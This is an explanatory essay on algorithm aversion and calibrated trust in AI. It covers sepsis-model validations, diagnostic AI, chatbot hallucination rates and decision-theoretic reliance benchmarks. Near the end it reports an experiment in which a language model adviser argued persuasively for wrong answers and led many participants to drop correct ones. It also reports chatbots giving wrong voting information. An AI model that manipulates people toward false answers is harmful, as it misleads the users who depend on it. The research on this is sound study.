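Both meta-analyses found that AI gets less favorable responses when the same participants respond to both an AI and a human. Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses, but Qin and colleagues found that robots drew more appreciation than intangible algorithms. The two analyses also disagree on whether people are more favorable to AI in their attitudes or in their behavior. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which pooled 287 effects from over 119,000 people, also found that AI's capability influences whether people accept it.

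### Beliefs about ability and dislike of algorithms

Even a clear preference for humans can have different sources. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates aversion that comes from beliefs about ability from aversion that comes from a dislike of algorithms. In her model, an evaluator knows whether a human or an algorithm produced a piece of work and also gets an imperfect impression of its quality by looking at it. Suppose two pieces look equally good. The human's advantage in the evaluation is

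[*p* / (*p* + *s*)] × (*H* − *A*) + *D*.

*H* and *A* are the quality the evaluator expects from humans and from algorithms before looking at the work. *p* is the precision (one divided by the variance) of that expectation, and *s* is the precision of the impression. *D* is how much more the evaluator dislikes accepting work from an algorithm than from a human.

For example, an evaluator might expect human work to be 10 points better than AI work, and also take 2 points off AI work because she dislikes AI. If her impression of the work is as precise as her expectation, the gap between her ratings of human and AI work of the same quality is ½ × 10 + 2, or 7 points. If her impression is nine times as precise, the gap drops to 3 points. If she can see the quality perfectly, only the 2 points from dislike remain. Researchers can therefore tell the two sources apart by making the work easier to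 judge, which should shrink the part of the gap that comes from beliefs but not the part that comes from dislike.

The part that comes from beliefs can be entirely rational. If an evaluator has good grounds to expect better work from humans, Bayes' rule requires her to give a human the benefit of the doubt when quality is hard to see. She makes an error if her expectation ignores evidence she has, or if she keeps relying on it when she could easily check the work. Dislike is harder to classify. Someone who finds chatbots unpleasant and gives up a little accuracy to avoid them is not mistaken about the facts. The same dislike is a fault in a physician if it makes her patients' care less accurate and has no other justification, because she is supposed to decide for their benefit. What an economist records as dislike may also include reasons worth considering, such as wanting someone to be accountable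 for the decision.

Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK, who judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct and earned £0.50 for each right judgment. Some participants read that economists had written the answers, some read that AI chatbots had, and some read nothing about the source. Half the participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, and half got policy questions that required judgment. Each person's score was the number of answers they marked correct minus the number they marked incorrect, ranging from −5 to 5. Attributing the answers to economists instead of chatbots raised the average score by 0.26 on the policy questions and lowered it by 0.12 on the mathematical ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

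The experiment is weak evidence that people have no aversion. Antoniou estimates that it had only about a 52% chance of detecting the effects she was looking for. The policy questions were also meant to be harder to judge, yet participants judged about 1.2 more of them correctly. If they were easier, the experiment did not vary the precision of people's impressions as the model requires.

### Harshness toward the unconventional option

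An algorithm is often newer than the human method it is compared with. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,199 people, that separated the effect of being an algorithm from the effect of being the less conventional method. In one, participants read about a college that screened applicants. Some were told that the usual method was a human admissions officer, and others that it was a computer program. The usual method had been in place for ten years, about 85% of colleges used it, and colleges depended on it. Participants then read that either the officer or the program had failed a test by missing 16 of 30 students who went on to fail. The other experiment used the same design with defective loudspeakers, and the human or program missed 12 of 30.

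When humans were the usual method, participants rated the program's failure at 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the officer's identical failure at 4.23. When programs were the usual method, they rated the program's failure at 4.91 and the officer's at 4.60. The gap between the two ratings shrank by about 60%, and by about two-thirds in the loudspeaker experiment. Much of the apparent harshness toward algorithms was therefore harshness toward whichever method was unconventional, but some harshness toward algorithms remained in both experiments.

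Recommendations for the future changed much more. The figures below are the shares of participants who still recommended the kind of decision-maker that had just failed.

| Task | Usual method | Recommended humans after a human failed | Recommended programs after a program failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Program | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
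| Loudspeakers | Program | 7% | 31% |

A researcher who asked only about seriousness would report aversion to algorithms in all four rows, while one who asked only for recommendations would report strong aversion in two rows, no aversion in one, and a preference for algorithms in the last.

Tariq and colleagues point out that favoring the usual method can be rational. Replacing a system that others depend on is expensive, and people may reasonably assume that a method in wide use for ten years works fairly well. The participants had read about these advantages, so their recommendations are not evidence of mere habit. The experiments used invented scenarios and did not vary the cost of switching, so they cannot show how much of the preference for the usual method was sensible caution.

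### Stated trust and actual choices

Stated aversion is a lower trust rating for algorithms than for humans, and revealed aversion is a choice of the human over the algorithm. The two measures can give opposite results, as Bo, Mok and Anderson found when they gave both kinds of test to large language models in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026). In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks. Every model gave humans the higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points.

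Bo and colleagues then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two. One forecaster was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better forecaster in half the trials, so a good judge would have bet on each about equally often. The models favored the algorithm on all six tasks. When the task was predicting student performance, they bet on the algorithm 70% of the time.

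The ratings and the bets also differed in what the models knew, because they saw a track record only when they bet. Someone could say "I generally trust doctors more" and still bet on a program with the better record without contradiction. The models' mistake was often betting on the algorithm when its record was clearly worse. Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models. These models' average trust ratings for humans and algorithms were nearly equal. They picked the better forecaster far more reliably, and they favored algorithms slightly more in their ratings than in their bets. These results aren't direct evidence about people, but they show how a trust questionnaire can give the wrong idea of what a decision-maker will do.

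Two measures of trust can give different results even among the same people. Antoniou asked participants how much they trusted algorithms or humans with six specific tasks, and how much they trusted algorithms in general to make accurate decisions. Among participants who evaluated chatbot answers, general trust predicted how favorably they judged the answers (p = .006), but average trust across the six tasks did not (p = .206).

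### Common misreadings

Later writers have often overgeneralized the 2015 result, which concerned what happens after people see an algorithm perform. Logg and colleagues found papers that cite it as evidence that people trust humans more than computers in general. Specialists seem to have accepted this broader claim. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the matchmaking experiment, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight on average. Participants actually gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight.

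Another misreading is to call a preference a bias without asking what the preference is based on. Two universities with co-authors on the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues described it quite differently. MIT called people "discerning" about where AI is useful. Sun Yat-sen University said in *For the first time, the mystery of AI aversion or appreciation* that aversion may come from "subjective psychological biases" rather than deficiencies in AI. That is possible in some cases, but a preference for humans where AI seems less capable fits MIT's description better.

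People also infer a general trait from a single choice. In the photograph experiment, each participant saw only one label. The researchers could therefore show that the two groups differed, but they could not identify anyone who would have answered differently under the other label.

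## Check whether the AI is better where it is used

Accusing someone of algorithm aversion assumes that the AI is at least as good as the human alternative. The 2015 experimenters could check this against the true results, but the hospital administrator has only read that the AI beats physicians on average. She still needs to know which physicians it beat, on which patients, by what measure, who measured it, and when.

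An average can be true and still be a poor guide to one hospital. Suppose a system is right about 95% of typical patients and 70% of unusual ones, while physicians are right about 88% and 80%. If *w* is the share of typical patients, the system's lead in percentage points is

*w* × 7 − (1 − *w*) × 10.

The system leads by 5.3 points in a trial where 90% of the patients are typical, but trails by 1.5 points at a referral hospital where half are. It is better overall only where more than about 59% of patients are typical. Even in the trial hospital, a physician who can recognize the unusual patients has good reason to rely on her own judgment for them.

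Researchers check for this problem with external validation, which means testing a model on patients whose data weren't used to build it, usually at another institution.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in many US hospitals, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

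Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system. The counts below follow from their results at the alert threshold Michigan Medicine used.

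| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Its alerts were right 843 times in 6,971, or 12%. A clinician who responded only to each patient's first alert would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, as Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Clinicians who responded every time a score crossed the threshold would have to examine 109 patients to find one with sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

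If a nurse ignored all the alerts and relied on her own assessment, each alert she dismissed had an 88% chance of being a false alarm. This doesn't show that she was right to ignore them, because 93% of all patients did not have sepsis. An alert was weak evidence of sepsis, raising the chance from about 7% to 12%.

The benefit the nurse lost by ignoring the alerts is more informative. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics. Staff might have treated the other 183 sooner if they had responded to the alerts, which is about one patient for every 38 alerts. The nurse gave up a small but real benefit to avoid a lot of checking. Whether that was wise depends on how long a check takes and what else she could do with the time. But she was not choosing a less accurate judgment over a more accurate one, since the model on its own missed two-thirds of cases.

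Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026). An outsider could easily have called this under-reliance, but the figure is close to the share of alerts that were right at Michigan. That doesn't show that staff picked out the right ones. Mirugwe attributes the figure to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failures.

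### Why the developer's figures were higher

Epic objected that Michigan had not tuned the model properly and had set a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, the company told Fierce Healthcare in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. This is a fair point, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases. The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC either, because the AUC covers every threshold. Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths matter more than an AUC, and the result may hold for Prisma Health even if the model did badly in Michigan.

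The disagreement was mostly about what to count as a successful prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after the clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

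A later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system found that the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. By then, clinicians already suspected sepsis, so a correct alert might tell them nothing new. In Mirugwe's summary, the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture.

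### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems on 227,091 patient visits while the old version ran silently. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or related tests. This time, the results were in line with the developer's own figures (0.83 to 0.86).

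The site mattered about as much as the version. The old version reached 0.84 at one health system, higher than the new version's 0.82 at Michigan. The threshold score for catching 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The Michigan results also show why a clinician might not notice the improvement. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% of the new version's alerts were right, and the published rates imply that it would flag about 19% of patients. In the 2021 study, 12% of the old version's alerts were right, and it flagged 18% of patients. A nurse would have seen almost the same number of alerts from both versions, most of them false, and could not have seen that the share of cases caught had risen from 33% to 60%.

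That comparison is rough, since the two studies defined sepsis differently. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The new version gives no reliable score without one. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and if they count as misses, the share caught falls to about 42%.

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition of sepsis based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the one researchers most often use, and 0.85 under one designed for public health monitoring. The 0.89 also depended on including the roughly two-thirds of patients who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC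 was only 0.75. A ward physician who found the scores less useful than the overall figure suggested could therefore have been right about her own patients.

More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version of the Epic sepsis alert in August 2025, and 95 were using the new one, according to the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues. Distrust of the alert may therefore be well founded at a hospital using the original version but out of date at one using the new version.

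### A system that beat physicians by a wide margin

The evidence for AI can also be much stronger than a skeptic expects. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

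These gaps are large enough to refute the claim that AI cannot diagnose difficult cases. A generalist with a puzzling patient has good reason to take a second opinion from such a system seriously. It is less clear from these results whether a particular clinic should follow the system instead of its physicians.

The size of the lead depends on which physicians the system is compared with. *"Better Than Doctors"* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report, gives a score of 22% for physicians without references. The system was 3.7 times as accurate as they were, but 2.3 times as accurate as physicians who could look things up. An earlier report on the system, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), put its accuracy at up to 85%, more than four times that of experienced physicians. The system's score has hardly changed since, so the ratio is smaller almost entirely because the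 physicians scored higher. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and neither took part in the 2026 comparison. A clinic may also be choosing between a physician alone and a physician who consults the AI, which is a different comparison.

The cases also differ from a clinic's. Journals publish difficult cases because they are unusual and instructive, while many patients in a clinic have minor complaints or nothing wrong with them. A system that excels at identifying rare diseases could still order too many tests for these patients. This worry is less serious because Microsoft considered the cost of tests and its emergency cases were more ordinary. But EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel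 Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the results will be more useful to a hospital than another simulated contest.

The Microsoft result is only indirect evidence in the case of the physician who admitted the man with chest pain. It comes from a different system, and finding the right diagnosis is a different task from deciding who can safely go home. The administrator would do better to look for results on her own hospital's chest pain patients.

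### Reliability varies by task and product

General-purpose chatbots are harder to judge than a sepsis model because people use them for so many tasks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on the factual questions it fails to answer correctly, and calls this the hallucination rate. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

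A rate of 59% means that the model guessed wrong, instead of declining, on 59% of the questions it did not get right, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has this rate on the rest. It gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, so more than a quarter of its answers are wrong. Another model answers only 50 correctly but guesses on 4% of the rest. It gives two wrong answers, or one in every 26. The first model gives more correct answers, but a user who cannot check them may reasonably prefer the second. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on this test, so its high guessing rate does not reflect a lack of knowledge.

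Products can also rank differently on another task. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports for NPR that 14% of the October answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. ChatGPT did much better than Claude here, although OpenAI's model had a higher guessing rate than Anthropic's in the other test.

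Results may also depend on how people access the model. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, while the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Either way, a voter who ignores a chatbot and checks with the local election office is hardly showing algorithm aversion, because that office runs the election and a one-in-ten chance of a wrong answer is high when she could lose her vote over a mistake.

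### When to look again

Well-founded distrust of an AI system goes out of date when the system improves. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a broad index of AI ability, while Google's previous model in the tier above its faster, cheaper Flash series scored 30. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the gain to fewer hallucinations. Google had released no model of this class for more than seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) notes that the company then released four models in seven weeks. Someone who stopped using Google's models in the summer after catching several invented facts had good evidence about a model that Google has since replaced.

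Published research lags behind in the same way. In October 2026, Mirugwe cited a 2025 meta-analysis in which generative AI diagnosed correctly 52% of the time, about 16 points below expert physicians. Microsoft's study of newer models appeared the same month. Even that study is already behind, because its system got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases* (Syzov, 2026).

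Trust can become outdated too, sometimes because of an update. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored three points lower than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' coding index, mainly because it omitted key facts from its answers more often. A programmer who had stopped checking the old version's explanations would have needed to start checking the new version's.

A change in use can have the same effect even when the software stays the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the original Epic model's alerts before and after COVID-19 reached each health system. Within weeks, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that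 there were too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. But the nurses were correct about the burden and had noticed it before anyone published the figures.

A workable rule is to record the version, the task and the date whenever one forms an opinion of a system, then look again as soon as any of these no longer applies:

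- The version has changed. This includes retraining and new settings or alert thresholds.
- The use has changed, because the system now handles different patients, different questions or a different step in the work.
- The opinion is older than the usual time between major improvements. For chatbots in 2026 that means a few months. For a hospital model that stays the same for years, an annual check is reasonable, with an earlier one if the number of alerts or errors suddenly changes.

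People can check a system again without relying on it. A hospital can run a new version silently, as Mass General Brigham did, and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. An individual can keep a set of questions with known answers and try them on each new version. A small test is enough to expose a bad system but not to show that a system is very good. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* representative cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Thirty correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row.

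Someone also has to tell users when there is a new model to test. When the four health systems switched to Epic's second version, they changed the model behind the alerts but not how staff worked with them. If the hospital didn't tell a nurse about the change and she kept ignoring the alerts, she might have been wrong about the new model through no fault of her own.

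## Work out how much reliance would be right

Suppose the administrator finds that the AI system predicts heart attacks better than the physicians in her hospital. A physician may still be wrong to take its advice every time. If the system is right in 70 of every 100 cases where it and the physician disagree, always following it means accepting 30 mistakes, some of which the physician might have caught. To say that the physician relies on the system too little, the administrator needs a benchmark for how much reliance would be right.

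Automation researchers have looked for such a standard since the 1980s. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers still had no agreed definition of appropriate trust. But the main proposals build on one another, and the later ones are precise enough to use in calculations.

### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting or underusing it "disuse". Misuse can lead people to monitor automation poorly or make biased decisions.

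They also named a third problem, abuse, which occurs when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for how it will affect users. This can lead users to misuse or disuse it. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because whoever set the alarm overlooked how rare the condition was. For example, if one patient in 100 has a condition, an alarm that goes off for 90% of patients with it and 10% of those without it will give 11 false alarms for every correct one.

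An observer can use these terms to describe underuse without blaming the user. But they include no standard for how much use would be right, so we can't use them to determine whether a nurse who ignores this alarm is making a mistake.

### Trust that matches capability

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See proposed that trust should match what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

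Trust should match capability on average, but Lee and See also want it to have good resolution, which means that it changes substantially when capability does. A physician's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Trust should also be specific to the function and the moment. A physician might trust a system's reading of heart tracings but not its discharge letters, and trust the reading less when an electrode has come loose.

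Capability also involves more than accuracy. In this account, people base their trust on a system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. A physician who suspects that the vendor designed the system to reduce admissions is concerned about its purpose, and accuracy figures may not resolve that concern.

Trust and capability have no common unit, so it is hard to check whether they match. If a system is right 80% of the time, nobody knows what score on a trust questionnaire would be correct. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) suggest ranges for one widely applicable questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. They label scores up to 2.30 "undertrust," scores from 2.31 to 3.60 "adequate," and higher scores "overtrust." To find the cutoffs, they had 711 people watch videos about police facial recognition and 227 people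 watch a news segment about paying by face. They compared each person's score with a plain description of that person's trust, such as "I trust it moderately."

Beltrão and colleagues did not measure how well either system worked. They assumed that moderate trust is usually right, so someone who strongly distrusts police facial recognition gets the label "undertrust" whether the system is excellent or terrible. The questionnaire also covers whether government rules protect the user, and someone whose government has no such rules has good reason to give a low score. The researchers say their ranges are "not normative" and call for interpretation in context, so citing a low score as evidence of bias ignores their warning.

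People whose trust matches a system's capability may still not rely on it appropriately. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Such gaps can arise for good reason. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

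### Distrust that is warranted

Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of a system's capability, so by their definition distrust is always a mistake, and they have no good word for rightly expecting a bad system to fail. Alon Jacovi and colleagues supplied the term "warranted distrust" in 2021. As Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues summarize the idea in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025), trust is warranted when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness, and distrust is warranted when the system is untrustworthy. Designers who add explanations to an AI should therefore aim to raise trust in good systems and distrust in bad ones.

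Few researchers measure distrust separately from trust. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 6% of papers on human-AI interaction do so. In their own experiment, 1,485 people observed trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and filled in the field's most common trust questionnaire. Its designers meant it to give a single score, but the answers fit two scores better, one for trust and one for distrust. Reporting only an average of the two may therefore hide how wary people are.

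On this account, whether distrust is warranted depends on the system, whereas warranted skepticism, as defined at the start, depends on the person's evidence and interests. These standards can give different answers when, for example, a physician has seen an excellent AI's errors but cannot get its overall record. Her hospital should want to correct her view but has no grounds to call her biased.

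### Counting good and bad decisions

In *Appropriate reliance on AI advice* (2023), Max Schemmer and colleagues measure behavior rather than attitudes. They take cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, and count separately how often people switch when the AI is right and how often they keep their own answer when it is right.

Suppose a physician and an AI disagreed about whether each of 100 patients was having a heart attack, so exactly one of them was right each time. Later tests showed that the AI was right in 70 cases and the physician in 30. She had followed the AI in 60 cases, and it was right in 48 of them. In the other 40, she had kept her own answer and was right in 18.

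She therefore made 66 correct decisions. She switched in 48 of the 70 cases where switching was right (69%) and held firm in 18 of the 30 where holding firm was right (60%). These two rates show how well she chose when to follow the AI, which can't be seen from her overall acceptance rate of 60% of disagreements.

Separate rates also make it harder to call her averse based on her overrides alone, because they show that she accepted 12 wrong recommendations as well as rejecting 22 correct ones. But she could score perfectly on both rates only if she always knew whether the AI was right. If the AI has a 90% chance of being right about a patient and she follows it, she has decided well even if it turns out to be wrong. Researchers call an assessment outcome-graded if it depends on how things turned out, and strategy-graded if it depends on what one could expect beforehand.

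### A benchmark from decision theory

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a standard for grading people's strategies for relying on AI. They were responding to a contradiction in earlier studies. When people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, researchers inferred that they had relied on it too little. But in some of these studies, most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

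The standard compares the real user with an ideal one who sees the same case and both answers, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. Four scores matter:

- The baseline, *R*₀, is the best score available without looking at individual cases. It is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher.
- The benchmark, *R*, is the ideal user's score when she chooses case by case.
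- *R*ₘ is the best score the ideal user could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real user did.
- *B* is the real user's score.

The user's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. She under-relies if this is below the ideal user's level and over-relies if it is above. The difference between her score and the benchmark then divides into two losses:

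reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by *R* − *R*₀ expresses it as a share of what a person could gain by deciding case by case whether to follow the AI.

For the physician, *B* is 66, and the baseline, the score from always following the AI, is 70. If something visible in each case shows whether she or the AI is right, the benchmark is 100. An ideal user who could follow the AI only 60 times would choose 60 cases where it is right, keep her own answer in the other 40, and be right in 30 of those, so *R*ₘ is 90. The reliance loss is (100 − 90) / 30, or 10/30, and the discrimination loss is (90 − 66) / 30, or 24/30. The losses add up to more than 1 because she did worse than the baseline.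 She should have followed the AI somewhat more often, but her main problem was telling when the AI was right.

Now suppose that nothing distinguishes one disagreement from another. The AI has a 70% chance of being right in each one, so the ideal user always follows it and scores 70. The physician, who followed it 60% of the time, relied on it far too little. The two losses are undefined because the benchmark equals the baseline, so the formulas would divide by zero.

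Real cases usually fall between these extremes. The table adds two examples in which the physician knows only whether each patient is typical or unusual. In the first, the AI is right about 54 of 60 typical patients and 16 of 40 unusual ones. In the second, it is right about 48 of 50 typical patients and 22 of 50 unusual ones. In every row, the AI is right about 70 patients in total, and the physician's behavior is the same.

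| What distinguishes the cases | Ideal reliance level | Benchmark | Best score at 60% reliance | Verdict on 60% reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 70 | 54 | Far too low |
| Typical or unusual (60 and 40 patients) | 60% | 78 | 78 | Exactly right |
| Typical or unusual (50 and 50 patients) | 50% | 76 | 74.8 | Too high |
| Everything | 70% | 100 | 90 | Somewhat too low |

The same physician relies on the AI too little, too much or the right amount, depending on what information we assume she has. An administrator who knows only that the AI is right in 70% of its disagreements with physicians, and that physicians follow it 60% of the time, cannot tell which is true.

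If nothing distinguished the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, anyone who followed it in 60 of them could expect a score of 54, and would score 66 or more, as the physician did, less than 1% of the time by luck. So something probably does distinguish the cases, and she can partly see it. Her judgment probably added something, even though she would have done better by always following the AI. A hospital might do better to find out what she is noticing than to order her to follow the AI.

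The benchmark measures how much room there is for improvement. It assumes an ideal user who knows how often the physician and the AI are each right in every kind of case, which no real physician knows. A shortfall therefore justifies criticism only if the physician could reasonably have had that information.

### What the benchmark changed in earlier studies

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three published experiments. In one, people used an AI to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by overriding it. Participants using the AI did worse than the AI alone, but the experiment was a poor test of whether humans and AI can do better together.

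Another experiment used logic questions from the law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than an ideal user would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the harm to their performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Helping them recognize the questions the AI gets wrong could therefore have improved their performance much more than lowering their general trust in it.

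In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Reliance loss was lower when they made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, but discrimination loss was slightly higher. Deciding first seems to have brought how often people relied on the AI closer to the right level, without helping them judge when to rely on it.

Estimating the benchmark is difficult when every case is different. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper limit by assuming the ideal user could have known the observed outcomes, which exaggerates what anyone could predict. They calculated a lower limit by grouping similar cases together, and reported that their conclusions held up. But choosing between these methods again means deciding how much the ideal user knows, and a critic who wants to make users look bad can choose the upper limit.

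The method also requires a choice between two answers. A physician who first estimates 20%, hears 4% from the AI and settles on 12% has adopted neither. Weight on advice suits numerical estimates like this better.

### Whether users can calibrate themselves

A common response to both misuse and disuse is to tell people to calibrate their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can do this by talking to an AI. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was a large language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against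 the participant's answer.

Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. "Unsure" means the researchers picked a question on which the participant had little confidence.

| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's confidence on the fifth question | Adviser right in all four earlier talks | Right in two | Right in none |
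|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people) | Yes | Very sure, and right | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | Very sure, and right | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | Very sure, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

People who got feedback relied much less on an adviser with a bad record, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, the adviser with the bad record was wrong in every conversation, including the fifth. Without feedback, it still persuaded 48% of people to give up a correct answer they had been very sure of. The adviser with the good record persuaded 38%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

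This happened despite a general warning in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct and that participants should think critically. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

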